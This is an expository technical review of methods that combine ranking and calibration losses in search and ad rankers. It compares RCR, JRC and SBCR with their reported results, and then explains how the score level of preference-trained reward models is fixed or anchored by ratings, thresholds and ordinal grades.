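With the weighted sum, increasing α steadily worsens calibration. NDCG@10 improves up to a peak and then only fluctuates, so raising α further worsens calibration without improving the ranking. Below the peak, the developer can choose from a wide range of trade-offs between calibration and ranking quality. Yan and colleagues recommend the method for this flexibility.

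The two-output models stay close to the well-calibrated end of the plots because the regression loss always trains the main output directly. Their ranking gains vary more. On Web30K with yes-or-no labels, both the two-output model and the weighted sum closed about nine tenths of the NDCG@10 gap between the pointwise model and softmax. On Istella, the two-output model closed 39% of the gap, compared with 80% for the weighted sum.

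Calibrated softmax stays close to the best ranking quality. Its NDCG@10 hardly changes over a wide range of y₀, while its calibration is best at an intermediate value. A developer can therefore tune y₀ for calibration without losing much ranking quality, but cannot match the pointwise model's calibration this way.

The exception is Istella's full grades, on which calibrated softmax was better than the other two methods at both ranking and calibration. Its exponential conversion may suit data in which almost all grades are 0, because very low scores all convert to predictions near 0.

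Yan and colleagues point out that in each of the four settings at least one of their methods compares well with Softmax-Platt, but the method varies with the data. On Web30K it is the weighted sum for yes-or-no labels and the two-output model for full grades, and on Istella it is calibrated softmax. A developer with new data would have to try all three.

### Five months of Google ads

Yan and colleagues also tested the weighted sum on Google's search ads. The baseline was the production model, a deep network trained with a pointwise log loss. They changed only the loss and trained each model continuously on five months of data. They lacked the resources to test the two-output model or calibrated softmax there.

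| Method | Average predicted click rate, compared with production | AUC within each query, compared with production |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | −99.6% | −1.8% |
| Softmax-Platt | 0.0% | −1.8% |
| Weighted sum | 0.0% | +0.9% |

The softmax model predicted about one click for every 250 that the production model predicted. For ads with low click rates, a uniform error of this size corresponds to a shift of about −5.5 in log-odds. Platt scaling corrected the average prediction but not the ranking. The weighted sum matched the production model's average and ranked better. Yan and colleagues say that an AUC gain of 0.5% already has a very significant effect on core business metrics. They report consistent gains from Google's live use of the method but give no figures.

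The loss of AUC is surprising because softmax ranked better than the pointwise loss on the public data. Yan and colleagues attribute it to the instability of long training with a translation-invariant loss, which is plausible because very large scores bring rounding errors. A uniform shift in scores cannot be the direct cause, since it leaves the order within each query unchanged.

Another possible cause is that queries without clicks contribute nothing to the softmax loss. Each term is multiplied by a label, so the loss is zero when all the labels are zero. Such queries are common in advertising, and they all contribute to the log loss. The weighted sum would solve either problem, so its success does not show which one mattered. Comparing AUC early and late in training would help to distinguish the two.

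A ranker trained with calibrated softmax also learns from queries without clicks. When all real labels are zero, the loss is y₀ ln(1 + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)), which falls as the scores fall. The ads test therefore doesn't show whether a reference item would have worked as well as the added log loss.

### Later use in advertising

By 2024, the weighted sum was a standard approach in industry, according to *A Self-boosted Framework for Calibrated Ranking*. The paper also notes as a drawback that the pairwise or listwise loss needs the results of one query together, so training examples cannot be thoroughly shuffled. A system with a purely pointwise loss can shuffle individual examples from different queries, which usually helps training. The two-output model and calibrated softmax also prevent thorough shuffling.

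Some companies still prefer to keep two separate models. Hallman describes an ad ranker at eBay that combines a pointwise model's predicted sale probability with a pairwise model's order:

log-odds of the new prediction = a × log-odds of the pointwise prediction + b_r

The variable r is the item's rank according to the pairwise model. Each rank up to 20 has its own constant b_r, and all ranks beyond 20 share one. The formula does not use the pairwise scores, so a uniform shift in them after retraining has no effect. Hallman did not seriously consider calibrating the pairwise scores directly, because they are not comparable across queries.

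In offline tests, the combination raised AUC by 0.27% compared with the pointwise model alone. Its calibration was comparable by one measure, but its average percentage error across ten bins was about 35% higher. In live tests against an older formula, an updated pointwise model raised one measure of ad revenue by 1.35% but lowered one measure of user engagement by 5.45%. With the pairwise ranks added, the same measures rose by 1.52% and 1.48%. These figures come from separate tests of two and three weeks, so they do not isolate the effect of the ranks. Hallman considers training one model on a weighted sum of losses a promising next step.

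## Making the ranking loss and the regression loss agree

Tuning the weight in a weighted sum of the log loss and the softmax loss cannot remove the conflict between them. *Regression Compatible Listwise Objectives for Calibrated Ranking* (Bai, Jagerman and colleagues, 2022) argues that the two losses pull the same scores towards different targets. For a result with click probability pᵢ, the log loss has the target ln pᵢ − ln(1 − pᵢ), and the softmax loss has the target ln pᵢ plus a constant for the whole list. The ln(1 − pᵢ) term varies from result to result, so no shared constant can make the targets equal. In the example with click probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, the log loss therefore requires a score gap of 1.253, while the softmax loss requires 0.693.

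The size of the conflict depends on how common clicks are. With click probabilities of 0.06 and 0.03, the two gaps are nearly equal, at 0.725 and 0.693, because ln(1 − p) is close to zero for both results. The objection should therefore matter little for ads that one user in fifty clicks, but it matters more for data such as the binary version of Web30K, where about half the documents count as relevant.

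### A list loss on probabilities

The Google researchers' regression-compatible ranking (RCR) keeps the log loss and changes the list loss. The softmax loss divides exp(sᵢ) by its sum over the list. RCR does the same with σ(sᵢ), the predicted click probability:

−(1/C) Σᵢ yᵢ ln [σ(sᵢ) / Σⱼ σ(sⱼ)], where C = Σᵢ yᵢ

The full loss is α times this term plus (1 − α) times the log loss. Leaving C aside for the moment, the expected list loss is lowest when each result's share of the predicted clicks equals its share of the expected clicks:

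σ(sᵢ) / Σⱼ σ(sⱼ) = pᵢ / Σⱼ pⱼ

The best scores for the log loss satisfy this condition, because σ(sᵢ) = pᵢ makes the two sides identical. In the example, scores of 0.405 and −0.847 minimise both parts, so they also minimise the sum for any α. The list loss alone does not fix the level of the predictions, because 0.4 and 0.2 give the same shares as 0.6 and 0.3. Only the log loss differs between the two pairs.

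A small example from the paper shows why the change could help ranking as well. The true click probabilities are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5.

| Predictions | Log loss | Softmax loss | RCR's list loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 2.060 | 1.099 | 1.099 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 | 2.060 | 1.135 | 1.097 |

The first model ties all three results, while the second ranks the best one first. Both models have the same log loss. The softmax loss, which is meant to improve the order, is lower for the tie. RCR's list loss is slightly lower for the correct order.

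The proof that the two parts agree replaces each click with its average before dividing by C, the number of clicks in the list, but C changes from one display to the next. Suppose a list has two results, with independent click probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3. When the user clicks both, each click counts as only half. The list loss is then lowest when the better result's share is 0.51 / 0.72, or about 0.71, instead of two thirds. Agreement is exact if developers don't divide by C, or if every list with any clicks has the same number of them. Otherwise a smaller conflict between the two parts remains.

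### Why graded labels are harder

For relevance grades, squared error is the natural regression loss to combine with the list loss. But raw scores can be negative, and the list loss then takes the logarithm of a negative share. Bai and colleagues avoid this by passing every score through softplus, ln(1 + exp(s)), which is always positive, and applying both losses to the result. The raw score that matches an average grade of 4 is then 3.98, and the one that matches an average grade of 1 is 0.54. They also tried the exponential function but found it numerically unstable in the combined loss.

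The method does not handle negative labels, and a document that always gets grade 0 has no finite best score. Both losses also treat grades as amounts on an evenly spaced scale. Yan, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Rank when Grades Matter*, criticise this assumption and the resulting loss of information about ordered categories. They study rankers that use more than one number to predict a grade.

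The assumption can also hurt the ranking metric, because NDCG's gain rises exponentially with the grade. A document that half the judges grade 0 and half grade 4 has an average grade of 2 and an average gain of 7.5. A document that everyone grades 3 has a higher average grade but a gain of only 7. A model that minimised both parts of RCR perfectly would rank the second document above the first, although NDCG favours the opposite order. The version of the paper published at a 2023 conference added "with Binary Relevance" to the title and limited the method to yes-or-no labels in its conclusion.

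### RCR on public data and YouTube

The public tests used binary-label versions of Web30K, Istella and a dataset from Yahoo's learning-to-rank challenge. The table compares RCR with the weighted sum and with a softmax model after Platt scaling.

| Method | NDCG@10, Web30K | ECE, Web30K | NDCG@10, Yahoo | ECE, Yahoo | NDCG@10, Istella | ECE, Istella |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax-Platt | 0.4578 | 0.1333 | 0.6993 | 0.1962 | 0.6839 | 0.0246 |
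| Weighted sum | 0.4665 | 0.1509 | 0.7008 | 0.1852 | 0.6861 | 0.0271 |
| RCR | 0.4680 | 0.1275 | 0.7050 | 0.1550 | 0.6900 | 0.0242 |

RCR is best in every column. Its advantage over the weighted sum is larger in calibration than in ranking, as the theory suggests. The claim that it consistently beats Softmax-Platt on regression metrics is slightly too strong, because its log loss on Istella is higher (0.0634 versus 0.0628).

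The comparison with purely pointwise training is less clear. The researchers chose the pointwise model by its log loss on validation data and the others by NDCG@10, which puts the pointwise model at a disadvantage in ranking. It still ranked better than the softmax model on Web30K, the reverse of what Yan and colleagues found in 2022. Across all settings, RCR offered the best trade-offs except on Web30K, where the pointwise model predicted relevance more accurately than RCR but ranked worse.

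YouTube's production search model predicted clicks with a log loss. The researchers trained each alternative on about a week of data, with a weight of only 0.001 on the list loss. The figures are changes from the production loss. AUC-PR, the area under the precision-recall curve, rises when clicked videos get higher predictions than unclicked ones across all searches.

| Loss | AUC-PR | Log loss | NDCG@1 | NDCG@10 |
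|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss plus softmax | −0.37% | +0.13% | +0.30% | +0.15% |
| RCR | +0.22% | +0.03% | +0.27% | +0.13% |

RCR improved ranking within a search slightly less than the ordinary weighted sum did, but it did almost no damage to the click predictions. AUC-PR depends only on the order of the predictions, although the researchers count it as a measure of regression accuracy. Log loss, the only metric in the table that depends on the predicted values themselves, became slightly worse. The researchers suggest that RCR may need more training steps to converge.

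In a live test on millions of users, RCR raised the rate of clicks from search by 0.66% and lowered the share of abandoned searches by 0.31%. YouTube then adopted it. The weighted sum was not tested live because of its effect on click predictions, so these figures compare RCR with the old pointwise model and do not isolate the benefit of making the losses compatible.

### Two outputs for each item

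Researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba resolved the conflict by giving the model more outputs instead of changing the function inside the softmax. Sheng, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Optimization of Ranking and Calibration with Contextualized Hybrid Model*, argue that a single score in a weighted sum has no clear meaning, because one loss treats it as the log-odds of a click and the other as a claim to the top position. Their joint ranking and calibration model (JRC) gives each item two outputs, t¹ for a click and t⁰ for no click. The predicted click probability is

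σ(t¹ − t⁰)

The first loss is the log loss of this probability. The second works across the items of a session, which in Alibaba's system means the ads one user sees within about ten minutes:

−Σᵢ ln [exp(tᵢ^y) / Σⱼ exp(tⱼ^y)], where y is item i's own label

For a clicked ad, the loss compares its click output with the click outputs of all ads in the session. For an unclicked ad, it does the same with the no-click outputs. Training uses a weighted sum of the two losses, as before.

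Sheng and colleagues justify the design by interpreting the two outputs as unnormalised log probabilities of an item and a label occurring together. The session loss then approximates how likely a given click is to have come from a particular ad. The running example gives a simpler reason why the losses can agree:

1. The session loss is lowest when the click outputs have shares in proportion to 0.6 and 0.3, so they differ by ln 2 ≈ 0.693.
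2. The no-click outputs have shares in proportion to 0.4 and 0.7, so they differ by ln(0.4 / 0.7) ≈ −0.560.
3. The difference t¹ − t⁰ is therefore larger for the better result by 0.693 + 0.560 = 1.253, exactly the gap that the log loss requires.

The log loss then only has to set the overall level. The two losses still leave one degree of freedom, because adding the same constant to both outputs of every item in a session changes neither loss, but this constant cancels out of the predicted probability.

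JRC also learns from sessions without clicks, which contribute nothing to an ordinary softmax loss. In such a session, the second loss is lowest when all no-click outputs are equal. Sheng and colleagues suggest that this smooths the predictions for unclicked items and so helps calibration.

The public tests of JRC used the Avazu ad dataset and a set of user records from Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. Neither had enough data per user to form sessions, so the loss compared items within each training batch. On Taobao, JRC raised AUC from the pointwise model's 0.8723 to 0.8765 and lowered ECE from 0.0217 to 0.0120. On Avazu, AUC rose from 0.7620 to 0.7649, but ECE also rose, from 0.0042 to 0.0065. JRC was only slightly better there than the simpler weighted sum of log loss and RankNet, which had an AUC of 0.7644 and an ECE of 0.0068.

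The production test used 1.8 billion ad displays from one day in November 2021 for training and 30 million from the next day for testing. In this test, the researchers computed AUC separately for each user and averaged the results, giving more weight to users who saw more ads.

| Method | AUC within user | Predicted / actual clicks | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 0.6642 | 1.116 | 0.0021 |
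| RankNet | 0.6710 | 25.0 | 0.4517 |
| Log loss plus RankNet | 0.6673 | 1.128 | 0.0024 |
| JRC, compared within session | 0.6705 | 1.098 | 0.0018 |
| JRC, compared within batch | 0.6654 | 1.158 | 0.0029 |

JRC ranked ads nearly as well as RankNet while keeping its predictions close to the actual click rate. It still predicted almost 10% too many clicks, so the improvement in ECE is modest. Most of the ranking gain depended on comparing ads from the same session. Comparing ads across a whole batch gave less than a fifth of that gain, and comparing ads shown to users of the same gender did no better.

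In a five-day live test in May 2022, JRC raised the click rate by 4.4% and revenue per thousand displays by 2.4% over the pointwise model. Like RCR's live test, this one did not include a weighted sum. To run JRC, Alibaba had to reorganise its training stream so that each user's displays from a ten-minute window arrived in the same batch.

### Comparing with an older model's scores

The Chinese video company Kuaishou wanted to avoid that reorganisation. *A Self-boosted Framework for Calibrated Ranking* (2024) points out that results from one search share the same user and query. Kuaishou trains on batches of 512 examples, with about nine results per search, so a batch of complete lists covers only about 58 searches. Its examples resemble each other more than randomly sampled ones would, which can cause overfitting.

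The self-boosted framework (SBCR) supplies the comparisons from stored scores. When a user searches, the live model scores the videos and the system records those scores with the user's clicks. Each training example then carries the recorded scores and clicks for its whole list. For a clicked video with current score s, the loss is

−Σⱼ ln σ(s − s̃ⱼ), over the unclicked videos in its list

where s̃ⱼ is a recorded score. For an unclicked video, the loss compares the recorded scores of clicked videos with s in the same way. Every term needs only one fresh score, so examples from different searches can mix freely.

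Suppose a clicked video currently scores 1.0, and the older model gave two unclicked videos 0.5 and 2.0. The two terms are 0.47 and 1.31. The larger term comes from the video the older model rated too highly, which is why the researchers call the method self-boosted.

The recorded scores also work like the reference item in calibrated softmax. They stay fixed while the current model trains, so adding a constant to all current scores changes the loss. They anchor the current scores only temporarily, because Kuaishou replaces the live model every few minutes and the recorded scores change with it. A log loss on the same scores provides a permanent anchor.

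SBCR then adds a calibration module after the ranker. The module divides the range from 0 to 1 into 100 intervals and fits a non-decreasing line in each. A network sets the heights of these lines from features of the user and the search, but not of the video, so the module cannot reverse the order within a list. The module trains on log loss alone, and its gradients do not reach the ranker. It is therefore close to a context-dependent post-hoc map that trains alongside the ranker.

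The paper justifies this separation with a proof that the pairwise logistic loss and the log loss always have different minima, but the proof contains an error. It assumes that the pairwise loss is lowest when σ(s₁ − s₂) equals the probability that the user clicks only the first result. In the running example that probability is 0.42, which would place the better result below the worse one. But only displays with exactly one click count in the pairwise loss, so it is lowest when the gap s₁ − s₂ is 1.253, the same as for the log loss. The minima do differ when clicks depend on each other. If no user clicks both results, the pairwise loss is lowest at a gap of 0.693, while the log loss is still lowest at 1.253.

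### Do the gains hold elsewhere?

Kuaishou's experiments also test RCR and JRC at a different company. All models started from the same checkpoint, trained on 1.88 billion examples from five days of video searches, and predicted the sixth day.

| Method | AUC within search | NDCG@10 | Predicted / actual clicks | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 0.6076 | 0.7269 | 1.018 | 0.0047 |
| Log loss plus softmax | 0.6095 | 0.7282 | 1.029 | 0.0065 |
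| Calibrated softmax | 0.6105 | 0.7302 | 1.153 | 0.0126 |
| JRC | 0.6102 | 0.7293 | 0.989 | 0.0049 |
| RCR | 0.6107 | 0.7298 | 0.988 | 0.0044 |
| SBCR | 0.6118 | 0.7315 | 1.009 | 0.0045 |

RCR and JRC both ranked better than the weighted sum and had a lower ECE, which supports using compatible losses. Both roughly matched the pointwise model's calibration. SBCR ranked best, and its ECE was nearly equal to RCR's.

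The log losses in these experiments are hard to interpret, so the other metrics are a safer basis for comparison. RankNet predicted 7.83 times as many clicks as users made and had an ECE of 0.544, which together imply a click rate of at most 8%. Predicting 8% for every video would give a log loss of about 0.28, yet Kuaishou reports 0.561 for the well-calibrated pointwise model. Alibaba's production figures have the same problem. They imply a click rate of at most 1.9%, for which a constant prediction would give a log loss of about 0.09, but the reported log loss is 0.30.

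It is also doubtful that shuffling explains SBCR's advantage. When the researchers trained the pointwise model on complete lists instead of shuffled examples, its NDCG@10 fell only from 0.7269 to 0.7267. Replacing the ordinary pairwise loss with the self-boosted one raised NDCG@10 from 0.7279 to 0.7315, but this also changed the shuffling. Using an older model's mistakes may have contributed more. At the chosen settings, the calibration module lowered the ECE modestly, from 0.0056 to 0.0045, while Platt scaling reached 0.0051. The module mattered far more when the ranking loss had 100 times the weight of the log loss. The ECE without it was then 0.1796, about 35 times as high as with it.

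A very small weight on the ranking loss was not best for calibration either. On Taobao, Sheng and colleagues had also found that ECE generally fell as the ranking loss's weight increased. Both results fit the explanation in *Understanding the Ranking Loss for Recommendation with Sparse User Feedback* that comparisons strengthen learning from unclicked items.

In live tests at Kuaishou, RCR raised the click rate by 1.01% and viewing time by 0.14% over the pointwise model, while SBCR raised them by 4.81% and 0.85%. The company considers a change of 0.2% significant. When SBCR served most users and so trained mainly on its own recorded scores, the gains over the old model were 5.70% and 1.28%. In offline tests, RCR achieved about three quarters of SBCR's gain in AUC within searches, which does not explain such a large difference between the two methods in live tests. Kuaishou did not test SBCR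 on public data, because the method needs a live system that records its own scores.

RCR was well calibrated at Kuaishou but not on Allegro's shopping data, where its calibration error was many times that of a conventional ranker with the context-dependent map from *MLPlatt*.

Researchers have since questioned parts of SBCR and JRC as well. In 2025, Bai and colleagues at Kuaishou, some of whom had worked on SBCR, argued that piecewise linear maps like the one in SBCR's calibration module fit complex patterns poorly. They proposed UMC, which uses more flexible curves.

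Yan, Li and Choudhary (2025), in *Hierarchical Group-wise Ranking Framework for Recommendation Models*, object to the infrastructure that JRC and SBCR require. Their employer, the finance company Credit Karma, also predicts conversions, such as purchases, which are often too rare within a session to provide useful comparisons. Their method sorts users into broad groups, then into narrower groups of increasingly similar users, and adds a listwise loss within each group to the log loss. Because this loss compares items shown to different users, it changes when all of one user's scores shift by the same amount, whereas a loss within sessions does not. They report better ranking and calibration. Alibaba's weak results from grouping users by gender suggest that the benefit depends on how similar the grouped users are.

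## Reward models trained on comparisons and how their scores are anchored

A ranker can learn the level of its scores from clicks or grades on single items. Most reward models have no such labels, because a comparison records only which of two answers a person preferred, which leaves a regression term no amount to predict. Developers must either use extra information to fix the level of the rewards or use the rewards only in ways that do not depend on that level.

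### A free constant for every prompt

People compare answers to the same prompt, and the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards. Adding a constant c(x) to the reward of every answer to prompt x therefore leaves the loss unchanged, just as adding a constant to every score for a query does in ranking.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, prove this for one way of collecting comparisons. A language model writes N answers to a prompt, a judge picks the best one, and the rejected answer is a separate random draw from the same model. With unlimited data, the loss is lowest at

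r(x, y) = ln [P_best(y | x) / P_model(y | x)] + c(x)

P_model is the probability that the model writes answer y in one attempt, and P_best is the probability that y is the best of N attempts. The formula determines the difference in reward between any two answers to the same prompt, but not c(x), the offset shared by all answers to prompt x. Pukdee and colleagues also require the rewards to average zero over all prompts and answers, but this removes only one overall constant. If two prompts have equal weight, raising all rewards on one by 5 and lowering all rewards on the other by 5 keeps the average at zero.

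### When the constant cancels

Many uses of a reward model compare only answers to the same prompt. The simplest is to generate several answers and keep the one with the highest reward. Adding an offset c(x) that depends only on the prompt x to every reward does not change which answer is kept.

Training a language model on the reward is less obvious. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the reference model. For one prompt, they maximise

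Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) ln [p(y) / p_ref(y)]

where p(y) and p_ref(y) are the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model give to answer y. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two models agree and grows as they move apart. The constant β sets the weight of the penalty. Lee, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models*, give the known solution:

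p*(y) = p_ref(y) exp(r(y) / β) / Z, where Z = Σ p_ref(y) exp(r(y) / β)

Both the solution and the cancellation follow in four steps:

1. Since r(y) = β ln exp(r(y) / β), the objective equals −β Σ p(y) ln [p(y) / (p_ref(y) exp(r(y) / β))].
2. The denominator inside the logarithm is Z × p*(y), so the objective equals β ln Z minus β times the KL divergence between p and p*.
3. Z does not depend on p, and the divergence is never negative. The objective is therefore highest when p = p*.
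4. Adding c to every reward multiplies exp(r(y) / β) and Z by the same factor, exp(c / β), so p* does not change.

Suppose the reference model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each and β is 1. Rewards of 2 and 1 lead to probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269, and so do rewards of 12 and 11.

Training methods often remove the constant explicitly. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several answers to each prompt and subtracts their average reward from each reward. The result, called the advantage, determines whether an answer becomes more or less likely. Rewards of 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3 give advantages of 0.3, 0, 0 and −0.3, and adding 5 to each reward leaves these advantages unchanged. Without this centring, the constant would still cancel in the average update, but it would make individual updates noisier.

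### When the constant matters

The constant matters when a decision compares answers to different prompts or compares a reward with a fixed number. Suppose a reward model assigns rewards of 2 and 1 to two answers to one prompt, and −1 and −2 to two equally good answers to another prompt. The loss is the same for both prompts. A developer who keeps answers with positive rewards as new training data would keep both answers to the first prompt and neither to the second.

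When rewards are combined in a weighted sum, their constants don't affect which answer wins, because the constants add up to another constant for the prompt, which cancels as before. How widely each reward's scores are spread still affects the result. Other combinations depend on the constants. Suppose one answer has a helpfulness reward of 3 and a safety reward of 1, and another has 2 for both. A developer who scores each answer by the lower of its two rewards would prefer the second answer, 2 to 1. If the safety model's rewards for this prompt were all 5 higher, the first answer would win, 3 to 2.

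Passing rewards through a curve such as the logistic function causes a similar problem. Rewards of 2 and 1 become 0.881 and 0.731, which are 0.150 apart. Rewards of 7 and 6 become 0.9991 and 0.9975, which are only 0.0016 apart, so a language model would learn almost nothing from a prompt whose two responses received those rewards.

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, show how far off the level can be. They tested Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on 26 million comparisons, on answers to questions in mathematics, science, code and other subjects. They treated the logistic function of the reward as the probability that an answer was correct. This gave a probability of 0.90 where the true rate was 0.47, and the ECE was 0.455. Platt scaling on 100 labelled answers reduced the ECE to 0.073. Much of the error was therefore common to all prompts,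 although an ECE computed over all prompts can miss shifts in opposite directions that cancel out.

### Multiplying the rewards

Multiplying every reward by k changes the optimum of KL-regularised training, whereas adding a constant does not. The multiplication replaces exp(r / β) with exp(kr / β), which has the same effect as dividing β by k. In the example with rewards of 2 and 1, doubling both changes the optimal probabilities from 0.731 and 0.269 to 0.881 and 0.119. If the multiplier varies between prompts, the language model moves further from the reference model on some prompts than on others, even with the same β.

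The usual version of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which cancels the multiplier in the advantages. The division also discards useful information about how much the rewards differ within a group, so a group of nearly equal answers produces updates as large as a group with clearly better and worse answers. Agnihotri and Kapoor leave out the division so that the size of their calibrated rewards still affects the updates.

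Bradley–Terry training fixes the multiplier in theory, because the gap between two rewards is the log-odds of a preference. But those log-odds depend on how the developer collected the comparisons. If each individual answer is rare, the formula from Pukdee and colleagues simplifies to

r(x, y) ≈ (N − 1) ln F(x, y) + a constant for the prompt

where F is the share of the model's answers that are no better than y. With N = 2, an answer at the 90th percentile has a reward 0.59 higher than the median answer. With N = 16, the gap is 15 times as wide, or 8.8. At β = 1, KL-regularised training would make the better answer 1.8 times as likely relative to the median answer in the first case and about 6,700 times as likely in the second. Yet the two reward models rank every pair of answers in the same way.

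The rejected answer usually comes from the same N candidates as the chosen one. If the judge is also perfectly consistent, the better answer always wins, and the loss keeps falling as the gap between their rewards grows. Limits on the network or on training time then determine how widely the rewards are spread.

### Direct ratings

The most direct anchor is a rating of a single item. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, collected both ratings and comparisons for 150 Chinese paintings, 50 in each of three categories, such as landscapes. In each category, five experts each rated every painting from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including composition and brush technique. The same experts then compared 612 of the category's 1,225 possible pairs on each quality, with ties allowed.

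The study's comparisons have the same structure as those in reward modelling. The experts compared paintings only within a category and on one quality at a time, so the comparisons form 15 separate groups. The scores in each group have their own free constant, as the scores for each prompt do in a reward model.

Zhao and colleagues used comparisons to order the paintings and a few ratings to set the level of the scores. They chose anchor paintings from different levels of the scale, each of which had received similar ratings from the experts. They built the scores in two ways.

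Anchored Elo starts from the rating system used in chess, in which the winner of each comparison gains points and the loser loses them. After each pass through the comparisons, the method moves every anchor painting part of the way towards a target based on its average rating:

new score = old score + α × (target − old score)

For example, with α = 0.1, an anchor with a score of 1,500 and a target of 1,600 would move to 1,510. Later comparisons spread this correction to the other paintings. Finally, a single logistic curve, fitted to the anchors from all 15 groups, converts the scores to a 1–5 scale.

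The other construction fits a version of the Bradley–Terry model with a separate probability for ties, and uses the same anchors and the same kind of final curve. The two sets of scores agreed on the winner in 98.5% of pairs and differed by an average of 0.157 points. Without anchors, the average difference was 0.282 points, and the two score distributions were statistically compatible in only 8 of the 15 groups, compared with all 15 when anchors were used.

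This agreement shows that the choice of ranking method matters little once the anchors are in place. Both sets of scores could still be too high or too low, because an error in an anchor's ratings would move them in the same direction. Zhao and colleagues describe the result as a scale that the experts agree on, not a universal one.

They also built training scores without human ratings. A vision-language model compared pairs of unlabelled paintings, and a fixed curve converted the resulting Elo scores to a range from 1 to 5. The curve gives the lowest-scoring painting 1.19 and the highest-scoring one 4.81, however good or bad the collection is. A model trained on the order of these scores ranked paintings much more like the experts did, raising the average rank correlation from 0.504 to 0.709. But without anchors, a score of 4.81 means only that a painting is the best of its collection.

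### Threshold labels

Raters can give a coarser kind of rating by answering a yes-or-no question about whether a response is good enough. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses two such questions to anchor a reward model that also represents disagreement between people.

Bradley–Terry rewards can express disagreement only through a small gap. If half of the annotators prefer each answer, the two rewards must be equal, whether the answers are nearly identical or people hold strong opposite opinions about them. Fang and colleagues therefore treat the value of an answer as a normal distribution with a mean r and a standard deviation s. The probability that answer a beats answer b is

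Φ((r_a − r_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

This flexibility makes the scale harder to determine. Fang and colleagues prove that the probability stays the same if every mean rises by the same constant, or if every mean and standard deviation is multiplied by the same factor. For example, means of 2 and 1 with standard deviations of 1 give a probability of 0.76, as do means of 20 and 10 with standard deviations of 10. Because each comparison is between responses to the same prompt, the constant and the factor can also differ from prompt to prompt.

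Two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, are enough to remove both freedoms. Suppose it is known how often an answer's value reaches each threshold. Call these probabilities q₁ and q₂, and let z₁ and z₂ be the corresponding points on the standard normal curve, so that Φ(z₁) = q₁ and Φ(z₂) = q₂. Then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s × z₁

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and 93.3% of people consider an answer at least acceptable while 69.1% consider it good. Then z₁ = (r + 1)/s = 1.5 and z₂ = (r − 1)/s = 0.5, so the mean is r = 2 and the standard deviation across people is s = 2. A single threshold would not be enough to distinguish a higher mean with more disagreement from a lower mean with less. It would be enough for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, where the amount of noise is fixed.

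The network has one output for the mean and another for the variance. Its loss is the sum of a log loss on the comparisons, with the share of annotators who preferred each answer as the label, and a weighted log loss on three classes (below both thresholds, between them, and above both). The threshold labels can come from a separate set of answers, because the network learns to predict them from the text.

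The weak point is the source of these labels. Existing preference datasets seldom include them, so Fang and colleagues derived them from the scores of another reward model or a language-model judge. They subtracted the average score over the training set and placed the thresholds at a low and a high percentile of the resulting scores. A "good" label therefore means only that the other model scored the answer highly. If that model learned from comparisons, its arbitrary constants pass into the labels, and all the answers to one prompt could be labelled good regardless of their quality. The proof also assumes that labels vary between people, but here a given score always produces the same label.

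In a simulation with known values, the model with two thresholds recovered both the means and the variances, while models trained only on comparisons did not. Fang and colleagues also report better results on four datasets in which annotators often disagree, in reward modelling and in using the rewards to train language models or pick the best of several answers. Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt changes neither which answer is picked nor the optimum of KL-regularised training, so the gains in those two uses probably come from better estimates of the differences between answers rather than of their overall level.

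### Ordinal grades

Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, give the model a fixed set of grades from 1 to 9. The reward model is an ordinary language model that reads a prompt and an answer. Its probabilities for the digits 1 to 9 as the next word, rescaled to add up to one, form a distribution over grades. The probability that the chosen answer beats the rejected one is the probability that its grade is higher:

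P = Σ p_chosen(s) × P(rejected grade < s), over all grades s

Training maximizes this probability. The final reward is the average grade under the distribution. Using the most likely grade instead created many ties and reduced performance by 8.7% to 17.5%.

A limited range of grades does not by itself fix the level. If the model is certain of its grades, 9 for the chosen answer and 8 for the rejected one give P = 1, but so do 2 and 1. Chen and colleagues therefore add labels that call each answer good, normal or bad, and assign these to grades 7–9, 4–6 and 1–3. For a good answer that beat a bad one, a simple version of the training objective is

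P(chosen grade is 7, 8 or 9) × P(rejected grade is 1, 2 or 3)

Grades of 2 and 1 now give a probability of zero. This version determines each answer's band but not its grade within that band, so the comparison no longer pushes the two answers apart once both are in the right band. The final method, region flooding tuning, widens the set of grade pairs that count so that higher grades for the chosen answer and lower grades for the rejected one always help. The difference between a 7 and a 9 therefore comes from the comparisons rather than from a label. Training can still include comparisons without quality labels.

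Chen and colleagues tested calibration on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, by combining the nine grades into the three bands. GPT-4o and human checkers verified the correct labels. All three models have 32 billion parameters.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 69.56% | 0.267 |
| Trained on comparisons | 81.04% | 0.106 |
| Trained on comparisons and quality labels | 90.90% | 0.052 |

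The test uses the same three bands as the training labels, which favours the last model. The accuracy column probably shows how often a model picks the right band, because the main results give different figures for choosing the better of two answers. In the main results, when Chen and colleagues added quality labels, accuracy fell from 91.3% to 88.9% on RewardBench and rose from 66.1% to 67.3% on a benchmark of answers that are objectively right or wrong.

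Experts also selected 100 clearly good and 100 clearly bad answers. The model trained only on comparisons scored most of the good answers above 5 and most of the bad ones below it. Comparisons do not determine where scores fall on the scale, so the dividing point of 5 probably came from what the language model learned about numbers before reward training. Training with quality labels moved the scores to 7–9 for good answers and 1–3 for bad ones. Answers of middling quality would be a harder test, because a model that used only the two ends of the scale could pass this one.

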